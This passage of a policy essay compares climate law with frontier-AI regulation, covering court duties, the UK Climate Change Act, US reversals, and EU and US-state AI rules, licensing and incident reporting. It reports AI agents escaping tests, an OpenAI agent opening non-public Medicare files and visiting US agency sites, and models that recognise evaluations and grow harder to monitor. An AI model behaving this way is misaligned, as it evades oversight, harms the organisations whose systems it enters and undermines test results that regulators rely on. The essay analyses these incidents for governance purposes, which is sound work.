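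The judges found that states are not entirely free to choose their pledges under the Paris Agreement, since the pledges must together be capable of meeting its temperature goal. They also held that every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the US has done, still has this duty.

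The duty requires effort rather than success. A state breaches it by failing to take the measures in its power, for instance by not regulating the emissions of private companies. Another state has to prove that this failure caused damage only if it wants compensation, which requires showing "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". A state that has suffered no injury can still demand that the breach stop.

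The opinion is not binding, but it interprets treaties and customary law that bind states. Mayer points out that the judges gave no clear method for deciding whether a particular state has done enough. He suggests that courts could consider several signs together, such as whether a state has long-term targets and consistent policies to meet them.

On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the ICJ's opinion on climate change by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The resolution calls for a report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The US voted against the resolution, objecting that it treated non-binding conclusions as obligations. States had already changed the draft significantly during negotiations, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations*. Climate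 Rights International complained in *UN* (2026) that the follow-up can't assess whether any state is complying.

Courts can use the opinion without waiting for the General Assembly. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights cited it in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The judges said that before authorising production, a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil, but they found no violation by Norway.

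### Should judges decide?

Climate policy requires choices between cheaper energy, faster emissions cuts and other uses of public money, and voters usually can't remove a judge who chooses badly. Georg Nolte, one of the judges who gave the 2025 opinion, warned that deriving a fixed emissions target from a state's general duty would require courts "to engage in climate policy".

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court answered this kind of objection in *Neubauer*. It reasoned that the constitution protects the environment partly because elections favour the short term and future generations have no vote, so politicians can't be the only judges of whether they have protected it.

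This is a good reason for courts to review climate policy, though it doesn't show that they should write it. The German judges had strong grounds for their ruling because they used the temperature limit parliament had put in the act. They accepted that parliament could change the limit if it did so openly and could justify a weaker goal under the constitution. The Dutch order is harder to defend because the judges chose the minimum cut themselves. Strong courts can also help opponents of climate policy, who have brought their own cases. The Grantham Research Institute's *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (2026) covers this trend.

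### Could courts stop a dangerous AI project?

Standing to sue over an AI takeover would be harder to obtain, because the harm has not begun and would threaten everyone alike. American federal courts generally require an injury that has already happened or is imminent. In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted it to make the government act against experiments at the CERN particle accelerator. She believed the experiments could create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court held that, however large the feared disaster, she had to explain coherently how it could happen.

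A plaintiff suing over AI would have better evidence, including the Hugging Face intrusion and warnings from developers. But the court would also hear from experts who think the risk is negligible, and AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's long record of assessments to settle the disagreement.

A claimant would also find it harder to identify a constitutional duty covering AI takeover. Article 20a and Montana's constitution protect the environment, so the claimant would probably have to rely on the state's general duty to protect life. German judges have given parliament wide discretion over that duty, even for nuclear reactors. The argument that won *Neubauer* is also hard to apply to AI, because AI development has no measurable equivalent of a carbon budget to use up.

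Causation may be easier to prove, and remedies easier to design, for AI than for climate change, because only a few companies train frontier models. A judge could order one of them to suspend a particular training run, or order a regulator to assess it first. The judge would have to act quickly. *Urgenda* took more than six years from the first filing to the final judgment, whereas a company can finish a training run in months. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but the claimant would need to know about the run and have enough evidence to justify stopping it.

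The duty to prevent cross-border harm could apply before any damage occurs. The International Court of Justice said that the required care increases with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and that a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". The state must also regulate private companies. If this reasoning covered AI, a government that let a company train a dangerous model without any safety assessment could be in breach even if the training caused no harm. It might also have to warn and consult other states.

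It is uncertain whether the reasoning covers AI, because the 2025 opinion concerns environmental harm. Two older sources support a broader duty. In 1949 the same court held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted rules on hazardous activities that cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. The rules apply even to activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which could include developing AI that might take over. However, the draft is not a treaty, and it applies only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. Harm from an explosion at a data centre would clearly qualify, but harm from a model that copied itself to foreign computers might not.

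Even a strong case might never reach a hearing. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the US nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. The UN General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, and neither country could veto the request. The court took 28 months to answer the Assembly's request for an opinion on climate change.

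## Climate laws that bind later governments

The German judges in *Neubauer* could hold parliament to a limit on warming because parliament had written that limit into law. Climate framework laws create such limits by setting a long-term target for emissions and a procedure for reaching it. They leave individual taxes, bans and subsidies to later decisions. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best-known example.

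No British law can bind a later parliament, because a simple majority can repeal it. A framework law can only make abandoning a climate promise slower, more public and more embarrassing for a government.

### The central-bank model

Economists developed the case for tying a government's hands by studying inflation. Suppose a government promises stable prices, and workers sign wage contracts that assume it will keep its word. The government can then create a short boom before an election by letting prices rise faster than workers expected. In a simplified version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government tries to minimise this loss:

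L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, and b is how much the government values the boom. Raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at rate π and to the benefit at rate b, so the government stops at π = b. Workers can work this out too, so they expect inflation of b from the start and there is no boom. If b is 5, the country gets 5% inflation and a loss of 12.5. A government that could keep its promise would have avoided both.

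In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about booms than the government does. If the banker's b is 1, inflation is 1% and the loss, by the government's own measure, falls to 0.5. But such a banker may do too little in a recession.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no loss of growth. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because a financial industry that opposes inflation also defends the central bank. If he is right, delegating policy to an independent body works only where a powerful group supports it.

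Governments face the same temptation in climate policy. A government can promise a high carbon price to attract investment in clean steel, then cut the price once the steelworks is running. It could let an independent body set the carbon price, as independent central banks set interest rates. Britain instead leaves the decisions to ministers and has an independent committee assess them publicly.

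### How the UK act works

The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the responsible minister to cut net emissions to at least 100% below their 1990 level by 2050, which means net zero. In 2019, parliament raised the target from the original 80%, as ClientEarth's *What is the Climate Change Act* explains. Ministers must also set interim limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, for five-year periods, about twelve years before each period begins.

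The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, followed this cycle. The Climate Change Committee, the act's expert adviser, recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes in February 2025, according to the blogger ekavc's timeline in *Thinking through the UK’s seventh carbon budget*. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), proposed the same figure on 2 June 2026. On 24 June, six days before the legal deadline, MPs approved it by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). The limit averages 107 million tonnes a year, about 74% less than the UK emitted in 2025. At least two general elections will be held before 2038.

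| Step | What the act requires | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a budget | Ministers propose it by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period, and parliament votes | Law: a court could order ministers to act |
| Following the committee's advice | Ministers must consider it and publish their reasons if they choose another level | Embarrassment |
| Making policies | Ministers prepare policies that they think will meet the budgets, and report them to parliament | Law: courts have rejected two plans |
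| Yearly progress report | The committee normally reports by 30 June and the government replies by 15 October | Law for the reply, embarrassment for its content |
| Loosening a budget | Ministers must show significant changes since they set it, take advice and win a vote | Law |
| Missing a budget | Ministers explain why and plan to make up the excess later | Embarrassment: the act sets no penalty |

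The High Court has twice enforced the duty to make policies. In 2022 it ruled against the government's net-zero strategy because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 it rejected the replacement because the minister had assumed that every policy would achieve its full planned emissions cuts. The government published a third plan in October 2025. The rulings required ministers to assess properly what their policies would achieve, but the judges did not choose any policies.

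The restriction on loosening a budget has also influenced policy. In 2011 the cabinet was divided over the fourth budget and adopted it only on condition of a review in 2014. The committee then advised that circumstances had not changed enough to meet the legal test, and the government kept the budget unchanged.

Ministers can still meet a carbon budget without cutting UK emissions to the required level. They can count foreign emissions cuts that the UK pays for, up to a limit that parliament approves. They can carry a surplus forward to loosen the next budget, or borrow up to 1% of it. They can also extend the deadline for replying to the committee. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) came out on 30 March 2023, more than five months after the usual date.

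### What the act has achieved

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2022, and is on course to meet the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Emissions are now 50% below their 1990 level. But the committee does not estimate how much of this fall the act caused, and there are several other explanations.

Emissions fell by about 9% in 2009, mostly because of the financial crisis, which helped the country meet its first budget, though only by about 1%. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, as power companies replaced coal with gas and renewables. A separate carbon tax on power stations, introduced in 2013, caused much of this switch. Marion Leroutier estimated that the sector's emissions between 2013 and 2017 were on average 20 to 26% a year lower than they would have been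 without the tax. The act may have made such a tax easier to pass, but the size of this effect is unknown.

A comparison with Germany also suggests caution. Germany had no framework law until 2019, yet by 2024 its emissions were about 48% below their 1990 level. The collapse of East German industry in the early 1990s explains part of that fall.

Meeting the fourth and fifth budgets would also not be enough to keep the UK on course for net zero, according to the committee, because parliament set them when the 2050 target was still an 80% cut. The UK's pledge under the Paris Agreement is stricter, requiring a 68% cut by 2030. The committee found credible plans for 44% of the emissions cuts still needed to keep that pledge, plans with some risks for another 15%, and no plans for 17%.

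### Evidence from other countries

The broadest statistical study is by Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser, who examined climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They compared each country's emissions before and after new laws, allowing for factors such as income and the business cycle. Each law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Ten laws more than three years old would therefore lower a country's emissions per unit of GDP by about 17%. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament, rather than government orders, and from countries with a strong rule of law.

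The study counts a minor energy-efficiency law the same as a framework law, so it can't show what a framework law adds. Countries that pass many laws may also have cut emissions without them. In 2024, Alina Averchenkova and colleagues studied framework laws specifically, interviewing experts in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. Interviews can show that officials and politicians now work differently, but not how much a law has reduced emissions.

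Parliaments have sometimes weakened stricter laws after governments missed the targets. Scotland set a legal target for every year and missed eight out of twelve. In 2024 its parliament dropped the yearly targets, along with a target of a 75% cut by 2030, and switched to five-year budgets. Germany's 2019 act required any ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit to produce an emergency programme. Transport kept exceeding its limit, and in 2024 the German parliament abolished the requirement for individual sectors. The British budgets may have lasted partly because they were easy to meet.

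### Should the committee have real powers?

The Climate Change Committee doesn't set prices or spend public money on cutting emissions, and it can't forbid anything. The Bank of England's rate-setters, by contrast, can change the cost of borrowing in an afternoon. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers may not tell the committee what to say in its advice, but they fund it through grants and can attach conditions.

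Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash argued in 2003 for giving an independent agency the power to carry out climate policy, so that investors would not have to trust politicians. In 2019 Jacques Delpla and Christian Gollier proposed a European carbon central bank, which would control the supply of emissions permits to keep their price rising steadily. Such a bank would address the commitment problem directly, whereas investors can learn very little about future carbon prices from a committee's opinion of the government's plans.

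The central-bank comparison is weaker on democratic consent. Inflation targets have wide support, and the public can see within a few years whether the bank is hitting them. A carbon bank would decide how much drivers pay and which factories close, in return for benefits that arrive decades later and depend on what other countries do. Its first unpopular decision would probably become an election issue. A more modest change would let the committee's recommended budget take effect unless parliament votes it down. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but a government could no longer avoid it by delaying.

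### The end of consensus in Britain

In 2008 the House of Commons passed the climate bill by 463 votes to 3. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the act if it won a majority. Ward (2025) criticised this promise in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Badenoch had supported the net-zero target when the Conservatives were in government, according to Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026). Reform UK, a party further to the right, has also pledged to abandon the target.

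The act is still in force. After the summer of 2026, the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to ask the Commons to support abolishing both the act and the committee. His party withdrew the plan the night before, according to the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*. She suggested the reason may have been procedural, because Bowie had just become the party's energy spokesman and the slot was for backbenchers. The party's policy has hardened, though. Since about the start of December, it has required anyone who wants to stand as a Conservative candidate to commit to scrapping the 2050 target, according to Bright (2026) in *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier*.

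Repeal would not need the support of most voters. In 2024 Labour won 63% of the seats in the Commons with 34% of the vote, and another party could do the same.

A government can also weaken climate policy without amending the act. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars by five years while keeping every legal target. In 2026, at about the time MPs approved the seventh carbon budget, Keir Starmer cut the energy department's capital budget to pay for defence, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*. Goals outside the act are even easier to weaken. Ministers have hinted that clean electricity by 2030 is more of a stretch target than a firm commitment, according to Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026).

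### The American reversal

The US Congress has never passed a framework law like the British one. Federal limits on greenhouse gases rested mainly on the Clean Air Act, an older air pollution law, and on the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding" that these gases threaten public health and welfare. A new president could therefore undo the limits without a vote in Congress, although the EPA had to follow a formal procedure and defend its reasons in court.

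President Trump ordered changes to climate policy soon after he returned to office in 2025. On 12 February 2026, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Twenty-four states, joined by cities and counties, sued in March. On 5 October, an appeals court refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

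In September 2026, the EPA removed most carbon limits on power plants by repealing its 2024 rules for existing coal plants and the strictest rules for new gas plants, with effect from 16 November. This was the fourth major change in eleven years (National Law Review, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026). The Obama administration issued a plan in 2015, the first Trump administration replaced it in 2019, and the Biden administration wrote new rules in 2024. None of those three sets of rules forced an existing plant to cut its emissions, because courts or the next administration intervened first.

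The EPA now wants to repeal the remaining power plant limits as well. In a 2026 fact sheet, it estimated that this would save $370 million over 20 years, about a thousandth of the $310 billion it claims for the main repeal. The larger effect would be legal, because the proposal would also withdraw the findings that support any such limits. If the courts accept the broader argument that the Clean Air Act does not allow rules aimed at climate change, a later president would need Congress to restore the limits, and the repeal would bind later governments more tightly than the rules did.

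### Law, investment and the groups that gain

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some American reforms last. Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986, but later Congresses opened new ones because nobody had built a business on the simpler tax code. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted because little of the old system was left to restore. New airlines had grown up under deregulation, old ones had reorganised or gone bankrupt, and Congress had closed the agency that set fares.

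The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants by 32% from 2005 levels by 2030. It never took effect, but the country reached the goal well before 2030 as gas and renewables replaced coal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). Repealing a rule does not bring back coal plants that their owners have already demolished. But falling costs drove the switch from coal only as far as it was profitable, and gas plants still emit carbon dioxide.

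Groups that gain from a policy do not always save it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to areas that vote Republican. Twenty-one House Republicans asked their colleagues in March 2025 to protect energy tax credits, but in July only two House Republicans voted against a law that ended the credits for electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power. The same law largely kept the credits for nuclear power, energy storage and carbon capture, so support within the governing party evidently helped. The endangerment finding was also repealed, although *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission* (Jenks and Dewey, 2026) describes the repeal as "largely unwanted by industry".

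The British government has contracts that guarantee many wind and solar farms a fixed price for 15 to 20 years, and repealing the Climate Change Act would not cancel them. A later parliament could still override the contracts, but the owners would demand compensation and other investors would become wary. In July 2025 Reform UK's deputy leader, Richard Tice, warned developers that his party would try to end contracts awarded in the next round. The government still awarded contracts for a record amount of renewable capacity in that round.

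A growing number of British jobs also depend on climate policy. A consultancy belonging to the country's main business lobby counted 1.1 million workers in the net-zero economy in 2025, according to Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*. Many of them would have other jobs without the policy, but they may still vote to keep their current jobs.

Investment in AI has the opposite political effect. Each new wind farm adds to the lobby for climate policy because its owners make money by replacing fossil fuels. Data centre owners make money from training and running the models that regulators would need to restrain, so they gain from weaker rules. Auditors, insurers and security firms would profit from strict AI safety laws, but they have far less money at stake than AI developers do. AI safety laws would therefore have to rely more on legal force than climate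 policy does, at least until the industries that profit from them grew.

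## National regulation of frontier AI

A regulator of frontier AI needs to know who is training powerful models, what those models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Developers hold nearly all of this information. Since 2023 several governments have passed laws to obtain some of it, but few of those laws let an official stop a dangerous project.

### The parts of a working system

| Part | What the regulator needs to know | Who knows it now |
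|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How much compute went into a model | The developer, and roughly its cloud provider |
| Registration | Who is building such a model and whom to call in an emergency | The developer |
| Testing before release | What the model does when somebody tries to make it cause harm | The developer and any testers it invites |
| Outside audit | Whether the developer follows its own safety rules | The developer's staff |
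| Incident reporting | What a model did, when and to whom | The developer, if its monitoring works; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Power to halt | Where the model is running and who can switch it off | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Penalties | Whether the developer broke a rule, and how much it earns | Mostly the developer |

Most laws use compute as the threshold because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common estimate is:

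operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", its term for harm on a large scale. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois are 10²⁶. Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would fall under the strictest European rules but not the three states' rules.

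Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and an agent with passwords and internet access can do more damage than the same model in a chat window.

The parts also depend on one another. An official can't suspend a model that nobody has registered, and a fine for reporting an incident late deters little if no outsider would discover it.

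### Six sets of rules

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. The entries for the three states follow Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits 2028 | 2023 | September 2026, voluntary |
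| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Public services that could sway opinion | Companies that signed |
| Registration | Developer notifies the Commission | None | Every two years | Every year | Filing with the internet regulator | None |
| Testing before release | Required | Developer publishes its own risk assessment | Same as California | Same as California | Security assessment | Internal controls |
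| Outside audit | Outside testing, but no yearly audit | None | None | Yearly | No general duty | Auditor reports to the company's board |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Within hours for major cyber incidents | None to any authority |
| Power to halt | Commission can seek withdrawal | None | None | None | Regulators can suspend a service | None |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on the law broken | None |

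The three state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid notes and copies, and state officials receive only a redacted report. The audit tests whether the company complied with the act, not whether its models are safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

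The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues give good evidence that this arrangement matters. They ran a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat with auditors who measured pollution from factories. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the act, so it could pay auditors from a similar fund.

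A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but no more than $3 million, or about 80 minutes of sales, in New York or Illinois.

China regulates AI more tightly at release. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* lists algorithm registries, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on synthetic content. China's security assessment mainly covers a model's output, including political content. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could run a very capable system internally without that assessment.

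The White House accord, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September, asks companies to control their models during training, set up a team to prevent intrusions and hire an outside auditor. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) points out that the auditor's reports go to a committee that Mark Zuckerberg identified as each company's own board. No public authority receives them, and the accord has no sanctions. The accord may still have a small legal effect, since a company that falsely claims to keep its promises could face legal action for deceiving customers.

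### Europe's first steps in enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an interface or the source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* shows that the office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious risk. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

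The office sent its first requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Another went to more than 30 companies that had not properly summarised their training data. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

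In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. At that point, the Commission had officially sent only requests for information.

The companies have a possible defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches in these cases. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On this reading, the act's most serious gap for AI takeover is that the Commission could punish a company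 after an escape but could not inspect the test beforehand.

The state laws are better on this point. Illinois requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every quarter, and California has a similar rule. But neither state can do much with a worrying summary except ask questions and publicise the danger.

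### Congress after the midterm elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January.

Several bills would give the federal government powers that no state has. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones:

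- The FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties, would require incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
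- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

The parties disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

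The elections don't guarantee any of this. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. President Trump has opposed binding safety rules, and overriding a veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats are divided over licensing and liability. House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the request is not binding. Its deadline is shorter than the states' ordinary deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days, though all three states allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In early December lawmakers still had no consensus on the core of a bill, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*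 (2026).

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published days later, according to Görgen.

Without exact dates for the first two events, we can only give ranges for the delays:

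June to August, before OpenAI knew: 32 to 91 days

August to 10 September, before the government knew: 10 to 40 days

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. Under a 72-hour rule, the Australian government would have heard between one and five weeks earlier. Shortening the first delay would have required a rule that OpenAI record what its agents did on other organisations' systems and review the records within days. An outside auditor could check that such monitoring works. The agents also visited websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI did not notice those intrusions until Transluce, an independent research lab, found them.

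No law then in force clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's 15-day rule applied by August, but it covers only "critical safety incidents", which generally means deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Opening confidential files probably doesn't qualify. New York and Illinois use very similar definitions, so their shorter deadlines might not have helped either. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the files, which in this case didn't know about the breach.

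A report to California would also have gone to the state's emergency office, which has no duty to pass it on to Canberra. Developers should have to notify the victim directly, and each government should name an office that answers such messages at any hour. Mengesha recommends public health as a model. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

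The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led study of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Why regulators fall behind

Laws take years to write and bring into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the original draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Illinois passed its audit rule in 2026, but the audits begin in 2028. Lawmakers can save time by setting the duties in law and letting an agency update the details. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the compute threshold.

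Regulators are also short of people. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff for 95 reactors and the country's other uses of nuclear material, and it recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Governments struggle to compete for AI specialists. In 2025 the general pay scale for American federal employees stopped at $195,200, while Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get such offers, but even ordinary salaries at AI companies are well above what most agencies can pay.

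With so few staff, a regulator has to rely on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Whistleblowers can provide some of the missing information, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them. But Virkkunen said that even developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

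A regulator that depends on the companies it supervises can come to serve them, which is known as capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how strongly a new flight-control system could push the nose down, and the system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency had delegated the work partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the same reasoning applies to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July 2026, and Görgen reports that it would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Such a body would have the expertise that governments lack, but it should not alone decide which failures the public hears about.

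Test results can mislead even an independent regulator if a model behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

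When a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, though recognising the test doesn't prove that it will behave worse. The problem may be growing. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that promotes AI audits, told the Associated Press. Regulators can respond by monitoring models in real use and by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

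### Can company structure do the job instead?

Some developers have tried to build restraint into their own legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. Directors of such corporations must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their decisions affect. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so outsiders who fear an AI takeover cannot.

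Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. They could therefore replace directors who ignored safety. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can dismiss them, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments on safety before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. These commitments have more force than a company's own promise because a public official can act if the company breaks them.

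OpenAI's history shows how hard such powers can be to use. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and main investor. The new structure did not prevent the intrusions of 2026 either.

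A good corporate structure can still help a careful board by giving directors who delay a profitable model a defence against angry shareholders. But it can't give the public any information or bind a competitor. Despite its structure, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because other companies might not pause.

### Should developers need a licence before training?

None of the six systems requires official permission to start training a frontier model. Supporters of licensing argue that intervening at release may be too late, because a model could escape permanently before then. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, happened during an internal test. Governments already require a licence before a nuclear reactor starts operating, even though most reactors never have a serious accident. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models. Some Democrats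 now propose a federal charter for AI companies, similar to the one banks need.

Opponents answer that early rules protect companies that are already large. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.05% for one with $20 billion. Data protection law offers some evidence. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the EU's privacy regulation led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and roughly halved the number of new ones. But that regulation applied to firms of all sizes, whereas a licence could apply only above a high compute threshold. The objection is stronger for developers who publish models for anyone to download, since they could not easily promise to control every copy.

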